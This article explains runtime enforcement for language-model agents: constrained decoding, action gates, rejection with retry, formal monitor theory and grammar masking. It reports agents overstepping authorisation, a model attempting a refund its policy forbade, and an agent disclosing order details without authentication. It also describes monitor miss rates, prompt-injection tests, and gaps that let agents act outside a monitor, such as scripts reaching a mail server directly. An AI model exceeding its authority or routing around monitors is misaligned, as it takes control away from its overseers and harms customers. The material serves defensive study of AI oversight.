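# Constraining generation in advance versus rejecting outputs afterward

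## Three places to check what a system produces

Runtime enforcement means checking a computer system's behaviour while it runs and stopping whatever breaks a rule. The rules are set out in a specification, which states precisely what outputs or sequences of actions are allowed. Engineers built such checks for ordinary programs long before language models existed, and now also build them for chatbots and for AI agents that send email, move money and edit files. In these newer systems, the check can go in three places: inside the process that generates the text, between a proposed action and the outside world, or after the output is complete, when the software can still discard it.

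### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Generation stops when the software draws a special end symbol. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a simpler variant that takes the most probable token each time.

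The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. If a model gives "Refund" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "approved" 0.4 after that, and the end symbol 0.9 after both, the complete reply "Refund approved" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

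Softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, so every forbidden text has some chance of being generated. Training can make a bad reply rare, but it cannot reduce its probability to zero. A reply with a chance of one in ten thousand will turn up about a hundred times in a million conversations. A high probability means only that a text is "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

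### From text to action

On its own a language model produces only text. An agent is a language model together with software that treats some of its texts as commands. The developer supplies a list of tools, such as a database lookup or a payment function, and describes the arguments each one takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, sets out the loop that follows:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
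2. The model's output contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model, with the tool's result at the end.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until an output contains no tool call. Normally that output is the reply to the user.

The model never runs anything. Between steps 2 and 3, a request to pay someone £500 is still only text, and the application's code determines whether any money moves.

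An agent's final reply may be the least important thing it produces. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that the main output of OpenAI's coding agent is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, with a closing message that only reports the change. A checker for an agent therefore has to look at the trace, which is the sequence of actions or tokens so far, as well as the replies. Any initial part of a trace is called a prefix.

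### The three mechanisms

Constrained decoding works inside the loop that generates tokens. Before each token is chosen, software sets the probability of every token that would break the specification to zero, and the model samples from the rest. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not expose for the full vocabulary, according to *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An outside developer can therefore apply the method freely only to models with downloadable weights. With a hosted model, the developer depends on the constraints the provider has built in.

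A shield acts between steps 2 and 3 of the agent loop. It lets through only actions it classifies as safe, either by offering the decision-maker a list of safe actions or by replacing an unsafe choice. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the decision-maker is a policy learned by trial and error. For language-model agents, "gate" is the more common term. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, places shields and gates in one lineage and describes a gate as able to allow a proposed tool call, block it, or substitute another.

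Rejection with retry checks an output only after the model has finished it. If the output fails, the software discards it and samples another, until one passes or the attempts run out. Kamath and colleagues fall back on this method for hosted models. Their system, Agent-C, samples a complete tool call, checks it against the specification, and prompts the model again if the call fails.

### The commit point

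A check can prevent harm from an output only if it happens before the commit point, the moment after which nobody can withdraw the output. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes checks on a complete plan before execution, checks on each action as it comes up, and analysis of the full record once the task is over. The last helps with auditing but cannot prevent harm during the task. Rejection with retry also examines a finished output, but it can prevent harm completely as long as that output is still a draft.

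The first place to check a reply is on the application's server, after the model has finished it and before the customer sees any of it. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* describes holding the reply until it is complete as the default for the company's API. The checker can read the entire text, and the software can discard ten drafts without the customer seeing any of them, but the customer waits longer for a reply.

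Many chat services avoid the wait by streaming, or showing the text while the model is still writing it. The reply then has many commit points, one for each piece that reaches the screen. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to filter a streamed reply. In synchronous mode, the filter briefly holds each chunk and scans it before the user sees it. In asynchronous mode, the chunks go out immediately while the scan runs in the background, so when the filter finds a problem, it can block only the text that follows. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes the same dilemma for moderators that need a complete reply, which either let harmful text reach the user before it is withdrawn or slow the service down.

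Holding back small chunks is a compromise, and its drawback is that half a sentence is harder to judge than a whole one. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) proposes training the filter to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are, whereas earlier filters looked for the point at which the text had already become unsafe. The forecasting filter did slightly better on streamed output, with a combined accuracy score of 81.9 out of 100, against 80.4 for an existing filter of the same size.

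A bank transfer has a single commit point, and failing to stop a bad transfer before then is expensive. Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sets three requirements for truly restoring an earlier state. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A transfer to a stranger's account fails at least the last requirement. The stranger may send the money back, but that compensates for the transfer without undoing it, and it may come late or leave other damage in place. A message that has been read also fails the last requirement, since deleting it does not make its readers forget it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered exposed any rollback mechanism.

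Developers can, however, postpone the commit point. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The reservations go through immediately, because the agent can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. The software queues the email, returns an acknowledgement to the agent, and sends the email only once the whole booking has succeeded. It handles transfers the same way. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid sends, the system released all of the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. That result assumes that every call passes through the system and that somebody has correctly labelled which effects are irreversible. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) also holds back irreversible effects, and validates the combined sequence of actions before releasing any of them.

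Labelling tools by how hard their effects are to undo is not trivial. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a draft registry of 536 agent tools and put 115 of them in the least recoverable class. One of them also reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI assistance. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were for a less recoverable class. This review was not independent, but it suggests that people setting up such a system will tend to underestimate how much of what an agent does cannot be undone.

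A tool call is a held-back draft until the application runs it. Software can therefore reject and resample a request to transfer money any number of times before the application makes the transfer, but not afterward.

### A shop assistant with five rules

The example here is an online shop whose customer-service assistant is a language-model agent. The agent can look up customers and orders, issue refunds and other payments, and send messages. The shop imposes five rules on it. Rule B comes from a retail benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used, and rules C, D and E adapt policies that Ray analyses for an email-and-payments assistant.

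- **Rule A.** The reply must be valid JSON, a text format that arranges data in labelled fields. This rule concerns format, and a program can settle it from the text alone.
- **Rule B.** The assistant must authenticate the customer before reading order details. Here the order of events matters, so the same lookup is allowed at one moment and forbidden at another.
- **Rule C.** The assistant may refund no customer more than a fixed sum per day. This one requires counting, with a running total for each customer and a clock that the assistant cannot alter.
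- **Rule D.** The assistant must never send personal data to an unapproved recipient. Whether a passage contains personal data is a question of meaning, and no simple pattern in the characters answers it reliably.
- **Rule E.** Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This is a promise about the future, and an unconfirmed payment never amounts to a definite violation, because the confirmation may still come.

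An output can have the correct format and still break a policy. In one of the benchmark's cases, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy forbids. Kamath and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, attempted the refund even though its instructions contained the policy. A format check would let such a refund request through. The case also shows why a shop would want to enforce its policy in addition to including it in the instructions.

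Rule B requires more than its wording suggests. A customer called Sofia Li asked to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent was running with DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model to judge the agent's output against written policies, but it still looked up the order and disclosed its details without authenticating anyone. The formal version of the rule in Agent-C requires an earlier identity lookup and sets three conditions: the lookup succeeded, the order exists, and the order belongs to the customer the lookup identified. Without the third condition, a customer could authenticate honestly and then read somebody else's order.

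Under rule C, with a limit of £200, a £120 refund is allowed on its own, but a second one to the same customer on the same day is a violation because the total is £240. A checker that checks one tool call at a time, with no memory of earlier calls, will pass both.

### Misses and false alarms

A checker can pass a violation, which is a miss, or flag an acceptable output, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of violations it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

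Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* supplies real figures. Auto mode is a classifier, itself a language model, that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised. Converted from the published rates, the counts are approximately these:

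| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 overstepping actions | 43 | 9 (misses) |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 40 (false alarms) | 9,960 |

The miss rate is 9 out of 52, or 17%, and the false-alarm rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. The miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The classifier's fast first stage, on its own, missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, removed most of the false alarms but let more of the overstepping actions through.

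For rules A, B and C, both error rates can in principle be zero if the shop's records are correct. Rule D requires a judgement about meaning, so any checker for it will make some errors of each kind.

Human reviewers also miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts of a coding session. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and missed 86%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 11%. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

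## Which rules a runtime monitor can guarantee

Even a monitor that never makes an error cannot enforce every rule. The hard case on the shop's list is rule E, which requires a confirmation to follow every payment. A monitor's guarantees depend on the rule and on what the monitor can do when it finds a problem. A monitor that can only stop the program guarantees less than one that can hold actions back and release them later.

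### Safety and liveness

In the theory, the trace of a run may be finite or infinite. Infinite traces represent runs of systems with no planned end, such as servers. A property is a rule that each trace satisfies or violates regardless of what happens in other runs. P(σ) means that the trace σ satisfies the property P.

With a safety property, every violation shows up at some finite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give this definition, where σ′ ≼ σ means that σ′ is a finite prefix of σ:

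∀σ: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ: ∀τ ≽ σ′: ¬P(τ)

Every trace that violates the property has a finite prefix, called a bad prefix, and every extension of that prefix also violates the property. Under rule B, a bad prefix ends when the assistant reads an order without having authenticated the customer, and authenticating afterward does not undo the violation. Under rule C, it ends with the refund that takes the day's total over the limit.

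With a liveness property, no finite trace is beyond repair:

∀ finite σ: ∃τ ≽ σ: P(τ)

Rule E is a liveness property. Whatever the assistant has paid out so far, the confirmations can still follow.

Many rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. One example is the rule that the output must be valid JSON. It is not a safety property, because text such as `{"refund":` is not valid JSON but can become valid. It is not a liveness property, because text that starts with "Hello" can never become valid JSON. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining liveness* that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the JSON rule, the safety part requires that the text so far can still grow into valid JSON, and the liveness part requires that the model finishes it.

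### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that blocks every refund enforces rule C perfectly and makes the assistant useless. The theory therefore sets two requirements. A monitor is sound if its output always satisfies the rule, whatever the program attempts. It is transparent if it leaves a run that already satisfies the rule unchanged. Ligatti and colleagues say that a monitor effectively enforces P if it turns every input trace σ into an output trace τ such that

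P(τ), and P(σ) ⇒ τ ≅ σ

The symbol ≅ means "equivalent for the purposes of this system". In the strictest version, the two traces must be identical.

"Unchanged" can mean two things here. Ligatti and colleagues compare whole traces, so their monitor may delay actions as long as it eventually releases them all. Ray requires transparency at every step, so a gate must let each action of a compliant trace through as soon as the agent proposes it. The answer for rule E depends on which definition is used.

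### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that observe each step just before a program takes it and can only let the step happen or terminate the program. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, for these reasons:

1. The monitor follows a single run, so the rule has to be one that each run satisfies or violates on its own.
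2. The monitor has no information about the future. Suppose the run so far violates the rule, but some continuation would repair it. If the monitor lets the program go on, the program may stop right there and leave the violation standing. If the monitor halts the program, it may cut off a run that would have turned out valid. Either way it fails one of the two requirements, so it cannot enforce a rule whose violations are repairable.
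3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation must show up in some finite prefix.

A rule that meets all of these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider describes the monitor's logic as a security automaton, a machine that changes state as actions arrive and halts the program if the current state doesn't allow the next action. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, and needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". An automaton for rule B would keep a similar record for each customer. Several monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules, so the shop can write rules B and C separately.

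If a rule is not a safety property, a monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that is. Schneider gives an example close to rule E, in which a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except deliver the service. This does not guarantee delivery, because the seller can simply stop. In the shop, the monitor would refuse every action after a payment except the confirmation. The assistant could then not look up the customer's email address between paying and confirming, which rule E permits.

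Being a safety property is necessary but not quite sufficient. Ligatti and colleagues add that a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace satisfies the rule, and that the empty trace must satisfy it. If the empty trace violated the rule, the monitor would have nothing compliant to output when the first action is a violation.

### Monitors that can hold actions back

An edit automaton, the stronger monitor that Ligatti and colleagues studied, can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of its own. It can therefore work as a buffer. It stores each action while the program continues as if the action had gone through, then releases the stored actions once the whole sequence satisfies the rule. Databases use the same technique for transactions.

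A buffer of this kind can enforce every infinite renewal property, again provided that the rule is decidable and the empty trace satisfies it. In an infinite renewal property, an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. The monitor can empty its buffer at each valid prefix, so it eventually releases every action in a valid infinite trace. An invalid infinite trace has only finitely many valid prefixes, and the monitor releases only the actions up to the last one.

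Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. One example is the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. A halting monitor cannot enforce this rule, because a run without an audit could still perform one later. A buffering monitor can enforce it by withholding all output until the audit happens. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, if valid output must be reproduced exactly, edit automata can enforce almost nothing beyond renewal properties. The one exception is when the monitor can work out the only valid continuation and produce it itself.

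The model assumes that the monitor can convincingly pretend to carry out an action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the program needs a reply to an email, because no reply will come until the email is actually sent. It can also fail for actions whose effect depends on when they happen.

### Actions a monitor can only observe

Schneider's model assumes that the monitor can stop whatever comes next, but nobody can stop a clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore separate controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions that it can only observe. Two of their examples both contain a time limit of three units:

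- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can block logins until enough time has passed. It can enforce this rule.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. After a request and three ticks of the clock, the run is still compliant, and the next tick breaks the rule. The monitor cannot prevent that tick, so it cannot enforce this rule, even though the rule is a safety property.

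Basin and colleagues proved that a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent. They also proved that this condition is sufficient if the rule permits the empty trace and a program can decide whether a finite trace is still acceptable.

The shop might try to make rule E enforceable by adding a deadline, so that a confirmation must follow each payment within an hour. The rule then becomes a safety property, since a payment still unconfirmed when the hour is up is a definite violation. A halting monitor still cannot enforce it, because stopping the agent does not stop the hour from running out. Enforcing the rule would require a monitor that can act without waiting for the agent. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) built EnfGuard, a tool that can issue commands at any time. A monitor like that could send the missing confirmation itself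 shortly before the deadline.

### Rules about sets of runs

Some rules are outside all of these classes because no single run satisfies or violates them. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a run leaks a secret depends partly on what the system would have done if the secret had been different.

Suppose the shop adds a rule that nothing the assistant tells one customer may depend on another customer's private data. A customer asks whether a camera is available, and the assistant replies that it is not. This reply leaks nothing if the assistant would have given it whatever the other customers had ordered, but it leaks a reservation if the assistant gives it only when a particular person has reserved the last camera. The trace is the same in both cases, so a monitor that examines one trace at a time cannot tell them apart.

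The shop can instead use a stricter safety rule that forbids the assistant to read any other customer's records during the conversation. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless lookups.

Alternatively, the monitor can compare several runs. Researchers call rules about sets of runs hyperproperties. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) describes a monitor that observes several runs in parallel and corrects them, and reports a prototype that enforced an information-flow rule. Some hyperproperties require that for every run there exists another run of a certain kind. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that observation alone can't settle whether these rules hold, because a missing matching run may still appear and a new run may arrive without a match. The monitor in that paper constructs the matching runs itself.

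### What a gate can enforce

Ray models a monitor that cannot terminate the agent and must allow or block each action as soon as the agent proposes it, because some actions are irreversible. A blocked action has no effect on the outside world, and the agent carries on. Ray assumes that the monitor gets exact answers to the questions the rule depends on, such as whether a message contains personal data.

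Ray's theorem, in its general form, is that a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when three conditions hold:

- At least one trace satisfies the rule.
- The rule is a safety property.
- The gate can recognise the rule's good prefixes, which are the finite traces that contain no violation yet.

A second version covers gates with limited memory, such as a fixed set of registers and counters. That memory must be enough to recognise the good prefixes. Rule C, for example, needs a counter for each customer and day.

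One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate keeps track of the actions carried out so far and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. In the example for rule C, it allows the first £120 refund and blocks the second, so the recorded total stays at £120. If the assistant then proposes an £80 refund, the gate allows it because the total would be exactly the £200 limit.

The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate did enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x violates the rule but has no bad prefix, so at every point along x, some compliant trace has begun the same way. If the agent proposes the actions of x one by one, the gate has the same information at each step as it would on a compliant trace, and transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of x, which makes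 it unsound.

The argument still holds if the gate can substitute actions, because a transparent gate must not alter a trace that could still be compliant. It also holds if the gate chooses at random. Ray shows that a random gate that must be transparent with probability one also allows all of x with probability one.

### The payment that has to wait

Ray uses a version of rule E to separate gates from edit automata. Here x is a payment followed by no confirmation, ever. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate has to choose:

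- If it blocks the payment, it has interfered with an agent that was about to send the confirmation, so it is not transparent.
- If it allows the payment, and no confirmation follows, it cannot take the money back, so it is not sound.

An edit automaton does not have to choose at that moment. In this example the assistant makes two payments and confirms only the first:

| The assistant attempts | The buffer then holds | Released to the outside world |
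|---|---|---|
| Pay £80 | Pay £80 | Nothing |
| Confirm | Nothing | Pay £80, confirm |
| Pay £50 | Pay £50 | Nothing |
| (session ends) | Discarded | Nothing |

The outside world never receives a payment without its confirmation, and the compliant part of the run comes out intact.

Ray's gate fails when an action is irreversible and the gate must decide as soon as the agent proposes it. Ray attributes the difference to irreversibility, which removes the power to delay an action and reissue it. That is true once the gate has let a payment through, but an irreversible payment can still wait in a queue beforehand, as Mohammadi and colleagues showed with their queue for emails and transfers.

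Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, built a monitor for language-model agents around this point. It can release an effect, refuse it, or defer the decision until just before the effect would become irreversible. How it defers depends on the action:

- File changes go into a private copy that only the agent can access.
- A request that needs only an acknowledgement waits at the boundary, and the agent continues with a stand-in reply.
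- A request whose real answer the agent needs cannot wait, so the monitor has to decide before sending it.

For the shop, a refund can usually wait, but an order lookup cannot.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and in 2.7% with Kairos. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without any defence. A strict version, which refused every action not approved under its written policy, stopped attacks about equally well but completed only 42.7% of the tasks. A language model judged the deferred actions, so the gain is not due to waiting alone.

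Waiting also lowered success rates. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, tasks in which the agent continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate under attack, and tasks with two or more kept 62%. In these cases, the agent is planning around actions that have not happened yet. If the monitor later refuses one of them, it has to notify the agent, because it cannot erase the stand-in reply from the agent's context.

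Buffering has two limits that matter for rule E in practice. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, the assistant cannot write it until the payment has gone through, and the payment can no longer wait for the confirmation. The other limit appears when every payment needs a confirmation of its own and payments overlap, as in this sequence:

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

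A shop's payments can overlap so that each is eventually confirmed but, after the first payment, at least one is always unconfirmed. A monitor that buffers actions until every payment is confirmed would then never release them. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern for a program that opens and closes several files or other resources, and conclude that the rule "whatever you open, you must eventually close" is not a renewal property. The shop can avoid the problem if the order of unrelated payments does not matter. The monitor can then release each payment together with its confirmation, and the result counts as equivalent to the original trace.

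### The three mechanisms as monitors

A filter that cuts off a streamed reply is a halting monitor. It can enforce a rule such as "never display a full card number" by stopping before the last digit, but only if it scans each piece before the customer sees it. The asynchronous filters that AWS describes do not do this. Cutting off the reply cannot enforce rule A, because stopping halfway through a JSON object leaves invalid JSON on the screen.

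Constrained decoding acts as a gate on tokens. It can enforce the safety part of rule A by removing every token after which the text could no longer become valid JSON. The liveness part needs something more, because the model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit. Ray's theorem applies directly to a shield or gate on an agent's actions.

Rejection with retry is the most powerful of the three for rules about a text, because the server buffers the reply until it is complete. Ligatti and colleagues note that when all runs are finite, every property is a renewal property. A monitor can then enforce any rule that a program can decide and that the empty trace satisfies. Since the draft is finite and complete when the server checks it, the rule can concern the whole text, for instance that an invoice's total matches its items.

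The condition about the empty trace now applies to the fallback. If no draft passes, the server must release something that satisfies the rule. An empty reply satisfies many rules, but it is not valid JSON, so rule A needs a prepared reply such as `{"status": "unavailable"}`. The guarantee covers only what the server has held back. If the assistant issued a refund while working on the draft, discarding the draft does not recover the money.

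For the shop's five rules, the results are:

| Rule | Type | Deciding at each step | Holding back and releasing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Valid JSON | Neither safety nor liveness | Only the safety part | Yes, with a valid fallback |
| B. Authenticate first | Safety | Yes | Not needed |
| C. Daily refund limit | Safety | Yes, with a counter and a trusted clock | Not needed |
| D. No personal data to unapproved recipients | Safety | Only with an exact test for personal data | Only with an exact test for personal data |
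| E. Confirm every payment | Liveness | No | Yes, while the payment can wait |

### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor, that the check is exact, and that the specification is correct.

Complete interception is hard. Schneider noted that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including obscure ones. Agents make this harder because many can write and run programs. A gate that checks calls to the email tool will miss a script that contacts a mail server directly. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, explains that rules refer to abstract events such as "send" while the computer performs low-level operations, so developers have to make sure the monitor receives the right event for each operation.

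*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) concludes that interception is complete only if isolation leaves the agent no other way to act. Hempel and colleagues therefore run the agent inside a virtual machine and put the monitor at the machine's boundary, where a tool call and a script the agent wrote itself produce the same kinds of file and network operations. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) assumes nothing about the agent's behaviour, so its guarantee holds even if an attacker has taken over the agent. It covers only the effects in the paper's formal model, and the monitor must intercept each one before it happens.

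Deployed software often fails this condition. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of them can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the action awaiting approval, while another action the agent had started in the same step went ahead, so the run could already have sent an email when a person clicked "reject". This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models on unmodified frameworks. It may be less common in everyday use, because the models made their changes one at a time on a benchmark of realistic customer-service tasks. Khan proposes a separate gate outside the framework, which blocked every violation in the tests, provided that every action passes through it.

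Even developers who try to intercept everything can overestimate their coverage. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a monitor that checks agents' tool calls inside the operating system. An early version of the paper claimed that the monitor checked all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The paper withdrew that claim after a later count found 59 paths, of which the monitor checked 43.

The assumption of an exact check fails for rule D. Ray's theorem counts this rule as enforceable only because it assumes the gate is told correctly whether a message contains personal data. Similarly, Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no effect escapes their system before the monitor releases it, but they do not guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects, so they measure that by experiment. An exact check also depends on the records it uses. If the assistant could alter the refund log, a gate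 that adds correctly would still approve the wrong refunds.

A monitor also enforces a mistaken specification as strictly as a correct one. If rule C counts refunds per account, a customer with two accounts can collect twice the limit without violating the rule.

Such mistakes become more likely as policies grow. The policy used in the agent-monitoring experiments in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Tether lets users state more briefly what the policy should achieve, for example that no secret ever leaves the machine. A language model then tries to prove that the policy guarantees this, or to find a sequence of actions that gets past the policy. The proof checker Lean verifies any proof, so an error by the language model cannot produce a false guarantee. The proof covers only the stated requirements. Automatic analysis is also limited, because for sufficiently expressive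 policy languages no program can decide in general whether a policy ever forbids anything.

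## Constrained decoding: removing forbidden tokens as the model writes

As a gate on single tokens, constrained decoding is only as good as its test for whether an unfinished text can still become valid.

### The algorithm

A completable prefix is a partial output that some continuation turns into a valid one. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define the set of completable prefixes like this, where L is the set of valid outputs and s ∘ s′ is the text s followed by the text s′:

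Lᵖ = { s | ∃ s′ : s ∘ s′ ∈ L }

The continuation s′ may be empty, so a complete valid output also counts.

To apply the test, the software has to keep track of where the text stands in relation to the specification. For simple patterns, such as a date, a finite automaton is enough. JSON allows brackets inside brackets to any depth, so it needs a parser with a stack that records which brackets are still open. Generation then runs as follows:

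1. The software turns the specification into an automaton or parser and puts it in its starting state.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The software finds the tokens that leave a completable prefix when added to the text so far. These tokens form the mask. The end symbol belongs to the mask only if the text is already a complete valid output.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one.
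5. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and updates the state of the automaton or parser.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the software draws the end symbol.

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, give the formula for step 4. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the sum of p over all tokens in the mask, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Z if t is in the mask, and 0 otherwise.

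Engines set the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before applying softmax, as Li, Dong and colleagues explain in *XGrammar-2* (2026). Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, those tokens get zero probability, and the division in softmax rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose the shop narrows rule A to one format, a JSON object with a single field, "refund", that holds a whole number of pounds. A customer has asked for £80 back. The table below uses invented probabilities and leaves out tokens with negligible probability.

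| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking and rescaling | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.70, `{"` 0.20, `{` 0.05, `Hello` 0.05 | `{"` 0.80, `{` 0.20 | `{"` |
| `{"` | `refund` 0.57, `amount` 0.40, `re` 0.03 | `refund` 0.95, `re` 0.05 | `refund` |
| `{"refund` | `":` 0.90, `_total` 0.10 | `":` 1.00 | `":` |
| `{"refund":` | ` "£` 0.50, ` 80` 0.45, ` 120` 0.05 | ` 80` 0.90, ` 120` 0.10 | ` 80` |
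| `{"refund": 80` | `}` 0.76, ` pounds` 0.20, `0` 0.04 | `}` 0.95, `0` 0.05 | `}` |
| `{"refund": 80}` | end symbol 0.60, ` Let` 0.40 | end symbol 1.00 | end symbol |

Without the mask, this reply would probably have started with "Sure" and failed rule A. The mask makes the reply valid, but rescaling at every step also changes the relative probabilities of the valid replies.

### Tokens and characters

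A grammar describes text character by character, but the model writes in tokens that can hold several characters. For example, the token `{"` contains both the brace that opens a JSON object and the quotation mark that opens a field name.

The same text can also come from different tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening square brackets, which a model can write as one, two or three tokens. The paper's method translates the grammar's rules into tokens, so it has to deal with this ambiguity. It can do so by putting extra spaces between the brackets, but the paper calls this workaround unprincipled because it relies on a particular tokenizer.

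The alternative is to keep the grammar defined over characters and run each token through the automaton one character at a time, accepting the token only if every character is valid. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) points out that an earlier method could wrongly accept a long token that begins correctly but ends in an error.

A system built at Netflix generates a program one segment at a time, and tokens often cross the boundary between segments. The token `({`, for instance, contains the end of one segment and the start of the next. The system handles this with a technique known as token healing. It lets the last token of a segment match only in part, then removes that token and requires the next one to begin with the part that matched, so the model can still write `({` as a single token.

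The system also has to detect when a segment is over. A pattern for whole numbers matches 8, 80 and 800, so a match doesn't show that the number is complete. Li, Rahili and Zhao therefore include in the pattern the character that must follow the number, such as a closing bracket. The number is complete when the model writes that character.

### Computing the mask quickly

Testing a hundred thousand tokens at every step would slow generation badly. XGrammar, a widely used engine, does most of this testing in advance. For each state of the parser, it sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always acceptable, tokens that never are, and tokens whose validity depends on the context. For example, `}}` is valid only if at least two objects are open. During generation, the engine looks up the first two groups and tests only the third.

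This works well when many requests share one format. Agents are harder to serve, because each request may come with a different set of tools, and each tool has its own format for arguments. In one test by Li, Dong and colleagues, each request came with 100 tools chosen at random from a pool of 1,908. About 80% of the grammar parts recurred across requests, though no complete grammar did. Their engine, XGrammar-2, stores masks for the parts and computes many of these masks only when generation reaches the relevant part. It prepared a new set of tools in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than a second. Generation with XGrammar-2 took at most 6% longer than generation without constraints.

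Independent measurements are somewhat higher. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two models with about eight billion parameters on vLLM, a common serving system. A JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, less than the factor of two or more predicted before the test. The slowdown was smaller because the software now computes the mask while the model is computing its scores. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measured a loss of 10% to 15% from XGrammar with a very small model serving 32 requests at once.

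These figures are for JSON and similar formats. Full programming languages have far larger grammars, and *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports one case in which XGrammar took an average of 0.65 seconds to compute the mask for each token. The paper's method goes through the parser's stack only once per step, and was up to 700 times as fast as the best earlier engine on programming languages.

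### From syntax to types

A program can be grammatical and still fail to compile. The usual grammars cannot express the rules of a language's type system, such as the rule that a function expecting text must not receive a number. Mündler and colleagues had open models write programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, and found that 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors.

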